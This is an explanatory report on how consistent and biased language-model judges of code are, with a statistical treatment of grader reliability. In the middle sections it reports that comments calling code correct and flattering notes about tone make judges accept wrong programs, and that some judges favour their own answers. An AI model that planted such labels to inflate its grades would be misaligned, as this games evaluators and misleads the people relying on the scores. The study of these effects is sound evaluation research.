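| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 58.6% | 65.8% | 50.4% |

A judge guessing at random between two options would repeat its choice half the time, so Qwen2.5-Coder's verdicts on tests were no more repeatable than random guesses. GPT changed its verdict about 15 percent of the time on programs and 30 percent on tests. Its verdicts on programs matched in 93.1 percent of easy pairs but only 78.5 percent of hard ones. Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict in only about 44 percent of cases, so its figures probably describe only the pairs it judged.

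These flip rates are mostly higher than Ayyagari's, but Zhao and colleagues left sampling on and used different models, so the difference doesn't prove that code is harder to judge consistently. Repeatability may also depend on the grading format, since scores in the repository-grounded rubric study barely changed when the judge regraded a patch with the same rubric.

A repeatable verdict can still be wrong. When Zhao and colleagues added a note praising the tone of one answer but left the code unchanged, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder's verdicts that matched rose from 58.6 to 86.1 percent.

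Earlier evidence shows that model judges are also inconsistent outside programming. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each. When the judges checked whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench conversations, it was lower, at 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively. Qwen 3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 percent of the conversations.

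### What repeated runs can fix

If the random errors of *n* gradings are independent and each has a standard deviation of *σ*, their average has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*. Four gradings halve the random error, and sixteen reduce it to a quarter. A constant bias *b* stays the same, so the typical total error (the root mean square) is

√(*b*² + *σ*²/*n*)

When Yagubyan's judges scored the same answer repeatedly on a ten-point scale, their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.60. The table combines that figure with a hypothetical one-point bias, such as a judge might have in favour of long comments.

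| Number of gradings | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 1.01 |

After sixteen gradings, the score is much more stable but barely more accurate. Even without bias, confirming a small gap takes many gradings. If the totals of word counters A and B had the same random error, each would need about 120 gradings to bring the 95 percent margin of error down to A's lead of 0.15.

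For yes-or-no verdicts, the equivalent of averaging is taking a majority vote. If a judge is right about a criterion 80 percent of the time, the majority of five independent verdicts is right 94 percent of the time. If the judge is right 40 percent of the time because it tends to misread the code, the majority is right 32 percent of the time.

Haldar and Hockenmaier found that taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy on the summaries from 59.1 to 61.4 percent for Llama, from 69.8 to 72.3 for DeepSeek and from 79.4 to 80.6 for Qwen. Turning sampling off made the verdicts repeatable but lowered accuracy slightly, to 58.4, 69.3 and 79.2 percent. Always choosing the most likely next token produces only one line of reasoning, and its verdict may differ from the one that most sampled explanations would lead to.

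Closer decisions require more runs. In Yagubyan's data, 3 runs were enough on average for a 90 percent chance of matching the majority verdict of all 50 runs, and 11 were enough for a 95 percent chance. For the less stable half of the tasks, a 90 percent chance took 15 runs. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Even after five identical verdicts on a program, the 95 percent interval for the probability of the opposite verdict extends to about 43 percent. A grader with a limited budget could judge every program a few times, then use the remaining runs on programs with split verdicts that affect the result.

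### New versions and reasoning effort

Repeated runs measure how much one version of a judge varies at one setting, so they don't show how verdicts change between versions. On Arena-Hard, the rankings by Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had a Kendall's correlation of 0.78, so the two versions ordered about 5 of 45 pairs of models differently. Two runs of the same version agreed more closely, with an average correlation of 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 for Sonnet 4.6. On the same MT-Bench answers, the average score fell from 8.33 with Sonnet 4.5 to 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6.

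A system graded by the new version could therefore look worse than one graded earlier by the old version, even if their programs were equally good. Recording the exact version helps, but providers retire models, as happened to an older Gemini model during Ayyagari's study. Keeping the graded programs lets evaluators regrade both systems with the same judge.

Many models also have a setting for how much reasoning they do before answering. Ayyagari tested Gemini only with the smallest allowance, 128 tokens. More reasoning might make verdicts steadier by letting the judge check the code properly, but it also produces more tokens, and two runs can diverge at any of them.

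Yuan and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the second possibility. On the easy programming problems, accuracy varied more for the two reasoning models (standard deviations of 1.7 and 2.3 points) than for the other two (0.8 and 1.0). But these were different models with different length limits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Ayyagari suggests an inexpensive test: have the judge grade 50 items ten times at the larger setting and compare the flip rates. For code, the items should include programs that people have already graded, because a change in reasoning effort could also change the judge's accuracy.

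## What model judges systematically get wrong about code

Grading a program again does not correct an error the judge makes every time. Such an error distorts a comparison between systems only if it affects some of them more than others.

### Missed defects

A judge that only reads a program can miss a bug that running it would expose. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Eight language models wrote functions for 184 Java and 190 Python problems, and the researchers added the human-written reference solution for each. The same eight models then judged whether each function was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with test results. All eight models date from before 2025, so the error rates describe older models. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge.

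| Language | Correct functions accepted | Wrong functions accepted | Kappa between judge and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72% | 50% | 0.21 |
| Python | 46% | 35% | 0.10 |

GPT-4-turbo accepted fewer wrong functions in Python than in Java, but it was stricter with all Python code and also rejected more than half of the correct Python functions.

If a judge makes these mistakes equally often for every system, they shrink the gap between systems without reversing it. The earlier formula for the acceptance rates of METR's maintainers applies here too, so the measured gap equals the true gap times the difference between the share of correct programs the judge accepts and the share of wrong programs it accepts. For GPT-4-turbo, that difference is 0.22 in Java and 0.11 in Python, so a true lead of 20 percentage points would look like a lead of about 4 points in Java and 2 in Python.

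GPT-4-turbo rejected 47 percent of the human-written Java functions but only 28 percent of all correct Java functions, so it must have rejected correct functions less often when models wrote them. Crupi and colleagues suggest this is because human code looks less natural to a language model. The mix of problems may also explain part of the difference, since the human functions covered all 184 problems, while the correct model functions covered only those that a model had solved.

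GPT-4-turbo also overestimated its own success more than other models'. On Java functions, its acceptance rate exceeded the test pass rate by 41 percentage points for its own code and by 19 to 35 points for the other models' code. The researchers classed the size of this self-preference as negligible.

To find out why the judges went wrong, the researchers read 15 wrongly accepted and 15 wrongly rejected functions per judge. In 37 percent of the wrong acceptances, the judge had missed faulty behaviour. In 32 percent it lacked information about other code that the function needed, and in 27 percent the task description was ambiguous. The most common reason for a wrong rejection (33 percent) was that the judge criticised statements that were not in the function or reported an existing feature as missing.

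Judges found planted bugs much more easily than the mistakes that models make themselves, so a test with planted bugs can make a judge look far better than it is at finding those mistakes. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both accepted, and made two new versions of each. One had a small bug, and the other behaved the same but was written slightly differently, for example with a "while" loop instead of a "for" loop. Both judges rejected at least 88 percent of the buggy versions. GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21 percent of the harmless Java rewrites and 36 percent of the Python ones. The judges did not grade the unchanged functions a second time, so some of those rejections may be ordinary run-to-run variation.

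Later judges are more accurate. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, which Zhao and colleagues later used in their repeatability tests. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the correct answer 82 percent of the time on average across programs, repairs and tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that does not reason at length before answering, did so 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current judges probably miss fewer defects than these figures suggest.

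### Programs that cannot run

A judge can even accept a program that Python cannot parse. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an earlier evaluation of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and two versions of it with additional training. In the original run, all three wrote invalid Python in about 0.4 percent of their answers. In the repeat, the base model's rate was the same, but the trained versions' rates rose to 63 and 67 percent for unknown reasons. Almost all the invalid answers from the worse version had mismatched brackets.

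The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, a 2024 model, was given a reference solution with each answer. It still accepted 61 percent of the worse version's invalid answers and 83 percent of that version's valid ones. The table compares that version with the base model on 421 problems, with 128 answers per problem.

| Measure | Base model | Damaged version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are valid Python | 99.6% | 33.1% | 66.5 |
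| Problems with at least one answer accepted by the judge | 97.2% | 96.4% | 0.7 |
| Problems with at least one accepted answer that is also valid | 97.2% | 66.5% | 30.6 |
| Problems with at least one answer that passes the tests | 44.2% | 28.3% | 15.9 |

If a problem counts as solved when any of 128 answers succeeds, a lenient judge has 128 chances to accept a wrong one. With one answer per problem, the judge did score the damaged version 16 points below the base model, but rejecting invalid answers would have widened that gap to about 56 points. The judge's leniency therefore raised the damaged version's score by about 40 points and barely changed the score of the base model, which rarely wrote invalid code.

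This was one incident with one old judge, but Python's own syntax check would have caught it without running any programs. Fetanat recommends publishing the share of valid answers next to any judge's score. The test results in the last row also need some caution, because for 257 of the problems the task did not mention the function name that the tests expected. In a separate run that gave the base model the names, the share of those problems with at least one passing answer rose from 12 to 79 percent.

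### Comments, names and length

Judges also react to features that don't affect what a program does. In *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected one correct and one incorrect human solution to each of 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five programming languages. They removed all comments, asked judges whether each program was correct, and then made one superficial change at a time. Most of the judges were 2024 models, so these results are also historical. The table gives GPT-4o's verdicts on the Python programs.

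| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment calling the code correct | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment saying an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Comment saying a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% |
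| An unused function added | 77.7% | 32.8% |

Most of the changes moved both columns in the same direction, making GPT-4o more lenient or stricter. The difference between the columns stayed between 43 and 51 points, so its ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones changed little. If every program in a comparison had the same comment, the gap between systems would hardly change.

Comments that label code as correct can make a comparison unfair when only one system writes them. If two systems each write correct programs half the time, a judge with GPT-4o's acceptance rates would accept 61 percent of the plain programs but 71 percent of those labelled as correct. The label had a larger effect on Llama 3.1 70B, which accepted 17 percent of the wrong Python programs without it and 42 percent with it.

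Long random names made most judges more lenient, even though people find such names hard to read. When Moon and colleagues varied the length with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, names of one random letter made it stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across judges and languages, but adding eight raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong programs from 37 to 53 percent. A comment that describes the wrong task is a real fault in the documentation, but the judge was wrong to count it against correctness.

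### Notes about an answer

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao and colleagues left both answers unchanged and added a note about each one to the judge's instructions. For example, the judge might be told that the first answer had "a confident, constructive tone" and the second a hesitant one. The flattering or distracting note was always about the first answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The table shows how often two small judges picked the correct program.

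| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct answer first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct answer second | Qwen3-4B, correct answer first | Qwen3-4B, correct answer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| Refined version | 86.9% | 16.8% | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| Written by a well-known model | 66.1% | 38.7% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
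| Long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 57.6% | 80.2% |

With the note about tone, Qwen2.5-Coder (a 2024 model) chose the first answer 92 percent of the time and was right in about half of all cases, the same as guessing. This is why its verdicts became steadier in the repeatability test without becoming more accurate. The note had a weaker effect on Qwen3-4B, but again changed which answer it chose more than how often it was right. Its average accuracy over the two orders was 71.5 percent without a note and 71.6 percent with the note about tone.

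The researchers also tested a GPT judge, but only with the correct answer first. Calling that answer a refined version raised the judge's accuracy from 80 to 89 percent, but a judge that simply chose whichever answer was called refined would produce the same result. Attributing the first answer to a well-known model raised the GPT judge's accuracy on programs by 2.5 points but lowered it on tests by 15.

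Both Qwen judges were less likely to choose a program described as long and detailed, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient as real code grew longer. The direction of the length bias seems to depend on the judge and on whether the code is actually long or only described as long.

### Order, ties and authorship

The first row of that table shows an order effect without any note. Qwen2.5-Coder did better when the correct program came first, and Qwen3-4B did better when it came second. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 14 percentage points between the two orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second answer on all three types of task, while Qwen3-32B favoured the first for programs and the second for repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest order effect. A preference for one position helps a system only if its answers appear there more often than the other system's.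 If positions are random, the preference mostly makes the gap between systems look smaller.

Pointwise grading avoids order effects, but the judges in CodeJudgeBench were much worse at it than at comparing two programs directly. Ten of them scored the programs in each pair separately from 1 to 5, and the higher score decided which program won. Every pair had one correct and one incorrect program, so each tie missed a real difference. On average, 49 percent of the pairs tied, with a range from 37 to 60 percent. Qwen3-32B gave the correct program the higher score in 39 percent of pairs and the wrong one in 11 percent, and the other 49 percent were ties. If a coin toss had settled the ties, it would have been right 64 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent when it saw both programs together. A scale with more points, or separate scores for several criteria, might produce fewer ties.

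A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the code, so a figure measured on one model's programs may not hold for another's. Judges did better on pairs of programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet than on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two sets contained different problems, so one may have been easier. The gap between judges is more informative. QwQ-32B beat RM-R1-32B by 15 percentage points on Claude's programs and by only 2 on Gemini's, perhaps because the judges respond differently to coding style or formatting. The experiment doesn't show that either judge preferred one model's code, because both programs in each pair came from the same model.

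### Different priorities

A judge can interpret two programs correctly and still choose differently from a developer because it prioritizes different qualities. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) developed TRACE, a method for estimating these priorities from choices alone. They collected about 500 pairs of answers for each of three uses: completing code as a developer types, editing selected code on request, and answering programming questions in a chat. Each pair included a record of which answer the developer had preferred.

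The method first has each judge choose between the two answers twice, once in each order. It then builds a list of criteria from a model's descriptions of how the answers differ and three engineers' explanations of their preferences. Another model, GPT-5.1, decides which answer is better on each criterion. The score *s*ᵢ for criterion *i* is 1 if the second answer is better, −1 if the first is, and 0 if they are equal.

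The last step is a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the choices. Leaving aside any constant term, it has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = Σ *β*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

where *p* is the probability of choosing the second answer and *β*ᵢ is the implicit weight of criterion *i*. If clarity has a weight of 0.7 for developers, they choose the clearer of two otherwise equal answers 67 percent of the time. If its weight for a judge is 0.2, the judge does so 55 percent of the time. TRACE fits one set of weights to the developers' choices and another to each judge's. The scores *s*ᵢ are the same in every fit, so a difference in weights reflects a difference in choices.

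Mittal and colleagues tested 13 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often judges agreed with the developer, counting only pairs where the judge chose the same answer in both orders. The last column shows how often a majority of other people agreed with the developer.

| Use | Best judge | GPT-5 | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 68.1% | 62.7% | 83.3% |
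| Edits | 56.1% | 53.4% | 66.7% |
| Chat | 67.4% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

The best judges were only 6 to 18 points more accurate than guessing, which would be right 50 percent of the time. But people did not agree perfectly either, and their figures come from only 30 pairs per use, so each could be off by about 15 points. In chat, the best judge may predict a developer's choice about as well as another person does. Leaving out the inconsistent pairs also makes the judges look more accurate. Based on the published accuracy figures, GPT-5 seems to have changed its choice on about 14 percent of completions, 17 percent of chats and 24 percent of edits when the answers swapped places. Some of those changes may be due to random variation between runs rather than the order of the answers.

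Across the three uses, eight criteria had significantly different weights for judges and developers. The clearest differences were these:

| Use | Judges gave more weight to | Developers gave more weight to |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | Functional and logical alignment | Explicitness and clarity |
| Edits | | Explicitness and clarity |
| Chat | Code explanation and clarity | Domain-specific detail and technical creativity |

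One completion had to count, for each day, how many days in a row a share price had stayed at or below that day's level. One version set the first day's result on a separate line, and the other handled every day in the same loop. The developer chose the first version, which was more explicit, but five of the eight judges with a consistent preference chose the second, which had shorter logic.

In chat, model judges tended to prefer longer explanations than developers did, despite instructions not to let length influence the verdict. A system that explains its code at length would therefore do better with these judges than with the people who use it.

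The weights are estimates that depend on GPT-5.1's ratings of which answer is clearer or more creative. Its scores were repeatable, with a correlation of 0.91 between two runs, but a developer might not agree with them. Criteria can overlap, so a bias against long answers might show up as a low weight for explanation. The developer isn't always the better guide, because someone who accepts a completion while typing may not have checked that it works. A judge that gives more weight to function could be closer to what a benchmark is meant to measure. If the rubric states its weights and the judge only scores each criterion, the judge's own weighting has less influence on the total.

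### Severity

Model judges can be strict or lenient in general, as human graders can. The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, estimates this severity together with the quality of the work. For a criterion with ordered levels, it can be written as

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

Here *P*ₖ is the probability that a grader gives level *k*, *θ* is the quality of the program, *δ* is the difficulty of the criterion, *α* is the severity of the grader, and *τ*ₖ is how hard it is to move up from level *k* − 1 to level *k*. *θ*, *δ*, *α* and *τ*ₖ are measured in logits. The model estimates all the terms from the full table of scores, so it can put programs on one scale even if different graders scored them, as long as the graders have enough programs in common.

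Sunkavalli fitted this model to the essay scores from twelve judges. The audit did not test code, so the effects may differ in size for code. Severity ranged from −0.38 to 2.34 logits. If the most lenient judge, choosing between two neighbouring levels, would pick the higher one 80 percent of the time, the most severe judge would pick it 21 percent of the time. On a second set of essays, in English, the judges' average scores were spread over 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1 percent.

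A judge's strictness can vary with the quality of the work. On two of the four English essay tasks, the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, which makes the best work look more ordinary than it is. On another task, they were harsher on the weak essays. The Rasch model assumes that a judge is equally strict with every program. If that were true, strictness would favour no system as long as the same judge graded them all.

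Human scores can correct for a model judge's severity. Sunkavalli compared each judge's scores with human scores on 100 essays, then subtracted the average difference from that judge's scores on other essays. The typical error fell from 191 to 160 points out of 1,000, and to 167 when only ten essays were used. The remaining error came largely from disagreement about particular essays, which subtracting a constant can't fix. The correction is therefore useful mainly for setting pass marks and comparing scores from different judges.

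Grading a fixed set of work with both the old and new versions of a judge can also show whether the new one is stricter or more lenient. For four of the five version changes in the audit, 20 essays were usually enough to detect the difference. The smallest change, an average of 19 points, required about 100.

### Halo

In a halo effect, one impression affects the scores on several criteria. A grader impressed by program A's readable code might give it a 7 instead of a 6 for handling bad input. With the original weights, A's lead over B would grow from 0.15 to 0.35, and A would pass the gate at 7. The effect raises the scores of systems with an obvious strength and lowers the scores of those with an obvious weakness.

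Sunkavalli measured halo by correlating, across criteria, what was left of the scores after the Rasch model had accounted for quality, severity and difficulty. Without halo, an essay that scores higher than the model predicts on one criterion should not systematically do so on the others. The average correlation was 0.26 for the twelve judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49.

It is still unclear whether model judges or trained people have more halo, because the estimates changed a lot with the method of calculation. A first comparison suggested that the judges had at least as much, but the judges and the people had graded different essays. When they graded the same ones, the median judge had lower correlations than the human raters. On the first task, the median judge had 0.19 and the human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the median judge had 0.37 and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59.

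Asking about each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the effect, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 for six inexpensive judges. But when a judge graded code in the student programming exam described earlier, separate calls made its marks too low and less like the human ones. A trial on programs that people have already graded would show which problem is worse for a particular judge.

### How well the remedies work

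Swapping the order of the two programs is the simplest protection in pairwise grading. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a program wins only if the judge prefers it both times. This stops a constant preference for the first or second answer from deciding a winner, but it requires twice as many judgments and produces more ties. It does not correct a preference for confident comments or long explanations, because these accompany the program in both orders.

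Hiding the author is easy and removes the effect of model names and other labels. The code itself can still reveal the author or contain comments that praise it, so an evaluator may want to remove some comments as well. Removing all of them slightly lowered judges' average accuracy in CodeJudgeBench, from 70.3 to 69.3 percent. Accuracy was highest, at 71.4 percent, when judges were given the system's whole response. An evaluator can remove claims about who wrote the program or whether it is correct without losing much. One solution for other comments is to hide them when judging correctness and include them when judging documentation.

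Running the code is the best remedy for missed defects, because comments don't affect whether a program crashes. Asking a judge to write tests is a weak substitute. When Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before its verdict, the average effect of the six superficial changes fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 on wrong ones. However, accuracy on the unaltered programs also dropped, from 71.6 to 66.8 percent.

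Tests also make systematic errors. Crupi and colleagues discarded 59 of their original 460 problems because the reference solution failed the tests, and another 27 because a function that did nothing useful passed them. Where tests are trustworthy, it makes sense to use them to grade correctness and to use the judge for criteria that tests can't cover. Otherwise, people can grade a sample of each system's programs to estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them.

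A reference solution gives the judge something to compare with, but none of these studies measured how much it helps by grading the same programs with and without one. A reference isn't enough by itself, since Fetanat's judge had one and still accepted most of the programs with mismatched brackets. A reference can also lead the judge to penalise other acceptable designs, as over-specified criteria do.

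## Dividing the variation in scores among its sources

Program A's 0.15 lead over program B could come from a real difference between the systems that wrote them, one grader's preferences or chance. Generalizability theory is a statistical method for estimating how much each source contributes. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced it in 1963, and it has been used mainly in educational testing. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) describes its two stages. A generalizability study measures how much variation each source adds. A decision study then uses those measurements to predict how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of tasks and graders.

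An exam measures students, and differences between its tasks and graders are sources of error. In a comparison of code-writing systems, the systems take the students' place.

### A score as a sum of effects

Suppose every system attempts every task, and every grader grades each result more than once. The score that grader *j* gives system *s* on task *t* in grading run *r* is

*X*ₛₜⱼᵣ = *μ* + *ν*ₛ + *ν*ₜ + *ν*ⱼ + *ν*ₛₜ + *ν*ₛⱼ + *ν*ₜⱼ + *ν*ₛₜⱼ + *e*ₛₜⱼᵣ

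where *μ* is the overall average and each other term is a departure from it.

| Term | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *ν*ₛ | System | One system writes better programs in general |
| *ν*ₜ | Task | Word counters score higher than compilers |
| *ν*ⱼ | Grader | One judge gives every program a lower score |
| *ν*ₛₜ | System by task | One system is unusually good at reading files |
| *ν*ₛⱼ | System by grader | One judge likes the long comments that one system writes |
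| *ν*ₜⱼ | Task by grader | One judge is strict about command-line tools |
| *ν*ₛₜⱼ | All three | One judge consistently misreads one system's word counter |
| *e*ₛₜⱼᵣ | Residual | The same judge gives the same program a different score next time |

The variance of each effect is called a variance component, such as *σ*²ₛ for systems or *σ*²ₛⱼ for the system-by-grader effect. If the effects are independent, the variance of a single score is the sum of these components.

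The system-by-grader effect is different from strictness. Suppose two judges give the systems behind programs A and B these average scores:

| | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 9.40 | 9.00 | 0.40 |
| Judge 2 | 8.40 | 8.50 | −0.10 |
| Average | 8.90 | 8.75 | 0.15 |

Judge 2 is stricter by 0.75 points on average, which doesn't affect the gap between the systems, but the judges also disagree about which system is better. After we subtract each judge's leniency and each system's average quality, judge 1 favours A by 0.125 points and disfavours B by the same amount, while judge 2 does the reverse.

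Real judges can disagree far more than this. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and grade one another's answers from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Gemini 3 Flash an average of 8.68 and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B an average of 5.99. Qwen gave both Gemini and itself an average of 8.02, which tied its own answers for first place, although they came last in the average of all five judges.

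### Reliability and the minimum detectable difference

When two systems face the same tasks and the same graders, the effects of task, grader and task by grader cancel out of the difference between their scores. The error that remains in each system's average is the relative error variance:

*σ*²(*δ*) = *σ*²ₛₜ/*n*ₜ + *σ*²ₛⱼ/*n*ⱼ + *σ*²ₛₜⱼ/(*n*ₜ*n*ⱼ) + *σ*²ₑ/(*n*ₜ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ)

Here *n*ₜ is the number of tasks, *n*ⱼ the number of graders and *n*ᵣ the number of times each grader grades each result. Averaging divides each effect's component by the number of separate values of that effect in the average.

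The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between systems:

*Eρ*² = *σ*²ₛ / (*σ*²ₛ + *σ*²(*δ*))

It is an intraclass correlation for a design with several sources of error, and researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum for a reliable measure.

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest gap between two systems that a design can distinguish from noise. Each system's average has an error variance of *σ*²(*δ*), so the difference between two averages has a variance of 2*σ*²(*δ*). Chance alone keeps about 95 percent of differences within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, which gives

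MDD = 1.96 √(2*σ*²(*δ*))

An observed gap must exceed this value to count as more than noise. A true gap of exactly this value will be detected only half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the true gap must be about 1.4 times this value.

Unlike the coefficient, the minimum detectable difference does not contain *σ*²ₛ, so it doesn't depend on how varied the systems are.

Both quantities depend on what the result is meant to apply to. In the study by Song and colleagues, two trained people and seven language models graded 30 students' answers to four writing tasks in Chinese. For the two email tasks, a single human rater's scores had a reliability of 0.85 if the conclusions applied only to those tasks. For conclusions about email tasks in general, reliability fell to 0.54, because students who did well on one email did not always do well on another. Likewise, a benchmark coefficient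 that treats the tasks as fixed shows how well graders can rank the systems on those tasks, but gives little information about how well they could on other tasks.

In the same study, the models differed less in average strictness than the two people did but ranked the students less consistently, so similar strictness is a poor guide to reliability. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the reliability coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for the models. Most of the models dated from 2023 and 2024.

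Strictness does matter when a score has to clear a fixed pass mark. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) breaks down the error in the average score on a safety benchmark with 141 graded answers and three model judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of that error, disagreements about particular answers for 16.7 percent, and differences in how the judges responded to the wording of their instructions for 12.4 percent. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Running all the study's combinations, at 120 times the cost, would reduce the standard error by only another 5 percent.

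### Why more tasks are not enough

Adding tasks is a common response to noisy scores, but one term in the relative error variance, *σ*²ₛⱼ/*n*ⱼ, does not contain the number of tasks. If a judge likes long comments and system A always writes them, A gains the same advantage on the thousandth task as on the first. With one judge and an unlimited number of tasks, every other error term disappears and the coefficient approaches

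*σ*²ₛ / (*σ*²ₛ + *σ*²ₛⱼ)

This is the single-judge ceiling. The minimum detectable difference likewise approaches a floor of 1.96 √(2*σ*²ₛⱼ). Only adding judges, or grading in a way that makes them agree more, can improve on these limits.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the ceiling with 350,000 judgments of answers from 42 systems (14 language models, each with three prompt configurations). Nine model judges each scored every answer overall from 0 to 5, three times. The prompts came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a fourth set that Anand had selected because different systems' answers to them received very different scores.

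Six of the judges were current models from two companies. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model and a second copy of one of the six, reached through a different provider. Anand considers the six the more realistic panel, since few people would choose the other three today.

| Prompts | Minimum detectable difference, nine judges | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed, nine-judge panel | Judges needed, six-judge panel |
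|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Selected prompts | 1.24 | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The minimum detectable differences are for 30 prompts, one judge and one run. The last two columns give the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 with 30 prompts and three runs, if the judges are similar to those in the panel.

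With the nine-judge panel, a single judge cannot reach a reliability of 0.8 on any of the four sets, however many prompts are used. With the six current judges, a single judge can reach it on three. The fourth, MT-Bench, falls just short, though its 95 percent interval of 0.68 to 0.87 includes 0.8. A benchmark's reliability therefore depends on the judges, and a published coefficient means little without the names of the judges used.

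With nine judges on MT-Bench, adding prompts does little to lower the minimum detectable difference. It falls from 0.63 points with 30 prompts to 0.54 with the benchmark's full 80, and Anand's variance components imply that it would fall only to about 0.47 with an unlimited number.

The selected prompts have the largest minimum detectable difference but also the highest six-judge ceiling. The systems' average scores spanned 2.63 points on these prompts and only 1.09 on MT-Bench, so larger errors distorted the ranking less.

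### Changing how the judges grade

Anand also graded the MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own protocol, which has different instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the 38 systems, 33 prompts and eight judges common to both protocols, the share of variance due to systems rose from 4.8 to 8.4 percent and the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. The number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

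The minimum detectable difference, converted to the same scale, fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. The new protocol therefore helped mainly by spreading the systems' scores further apart. The instructions, scale and reference answers changed together, so the experiment does not show which of them was responsible.

The number of prompts needed rises steeply as the coefficient approaches its maximum. Under MT-Bench's protocol, one judge needs 77 prompts to reach a coefficient of 0.75 and 209 to reach 0.78, and cannot reach 0.80 with any number of prompts. Two judges reach 0.75 with 30 prompts.

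The largest change came from pairwise grading. Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed model, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts, judging every pair twice in each order. After Anand left out incomplete data and averaged the two orders, the single-judge ceiling was 0.986, with a 95 percent interval of 0.934 to 1. The judges mostly agreed about how often each system beat GPT-4o mini, although they had disagreed about what scores answers deserved.

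Some of this improvement may come from the choice of systems, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini and had win rates between 10 and 87 percent. Without the models from 2023, the ceiling was 0.954 or 0.974, depending on the order of the answers, with an interval of 0.824 to 0.983 for the lower figure. Anand points out that even 0.824 is higher than every scoring ceiling from the nine-judge panel. But with the six current judges, the scoring ceilings were 0.829 to 0.929 on three of the four sets, so the advantage of pairwise grading over scoring with good judges is less certain.

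One judge may also be unable to separate close competitors, even with a ceiling of 0.986. The system-by-judge variance in the pairwise experiment was 0.0011, so the minimum detectable difference with one judge can't fall below 1.96 √(2 × 0.0011), or 9.2 percentage points of win rate. With 805 prompts, the full size of AlpacaEval 2, it was 9.8 points. The coefficient was high because most of the systems were much further apart than that.

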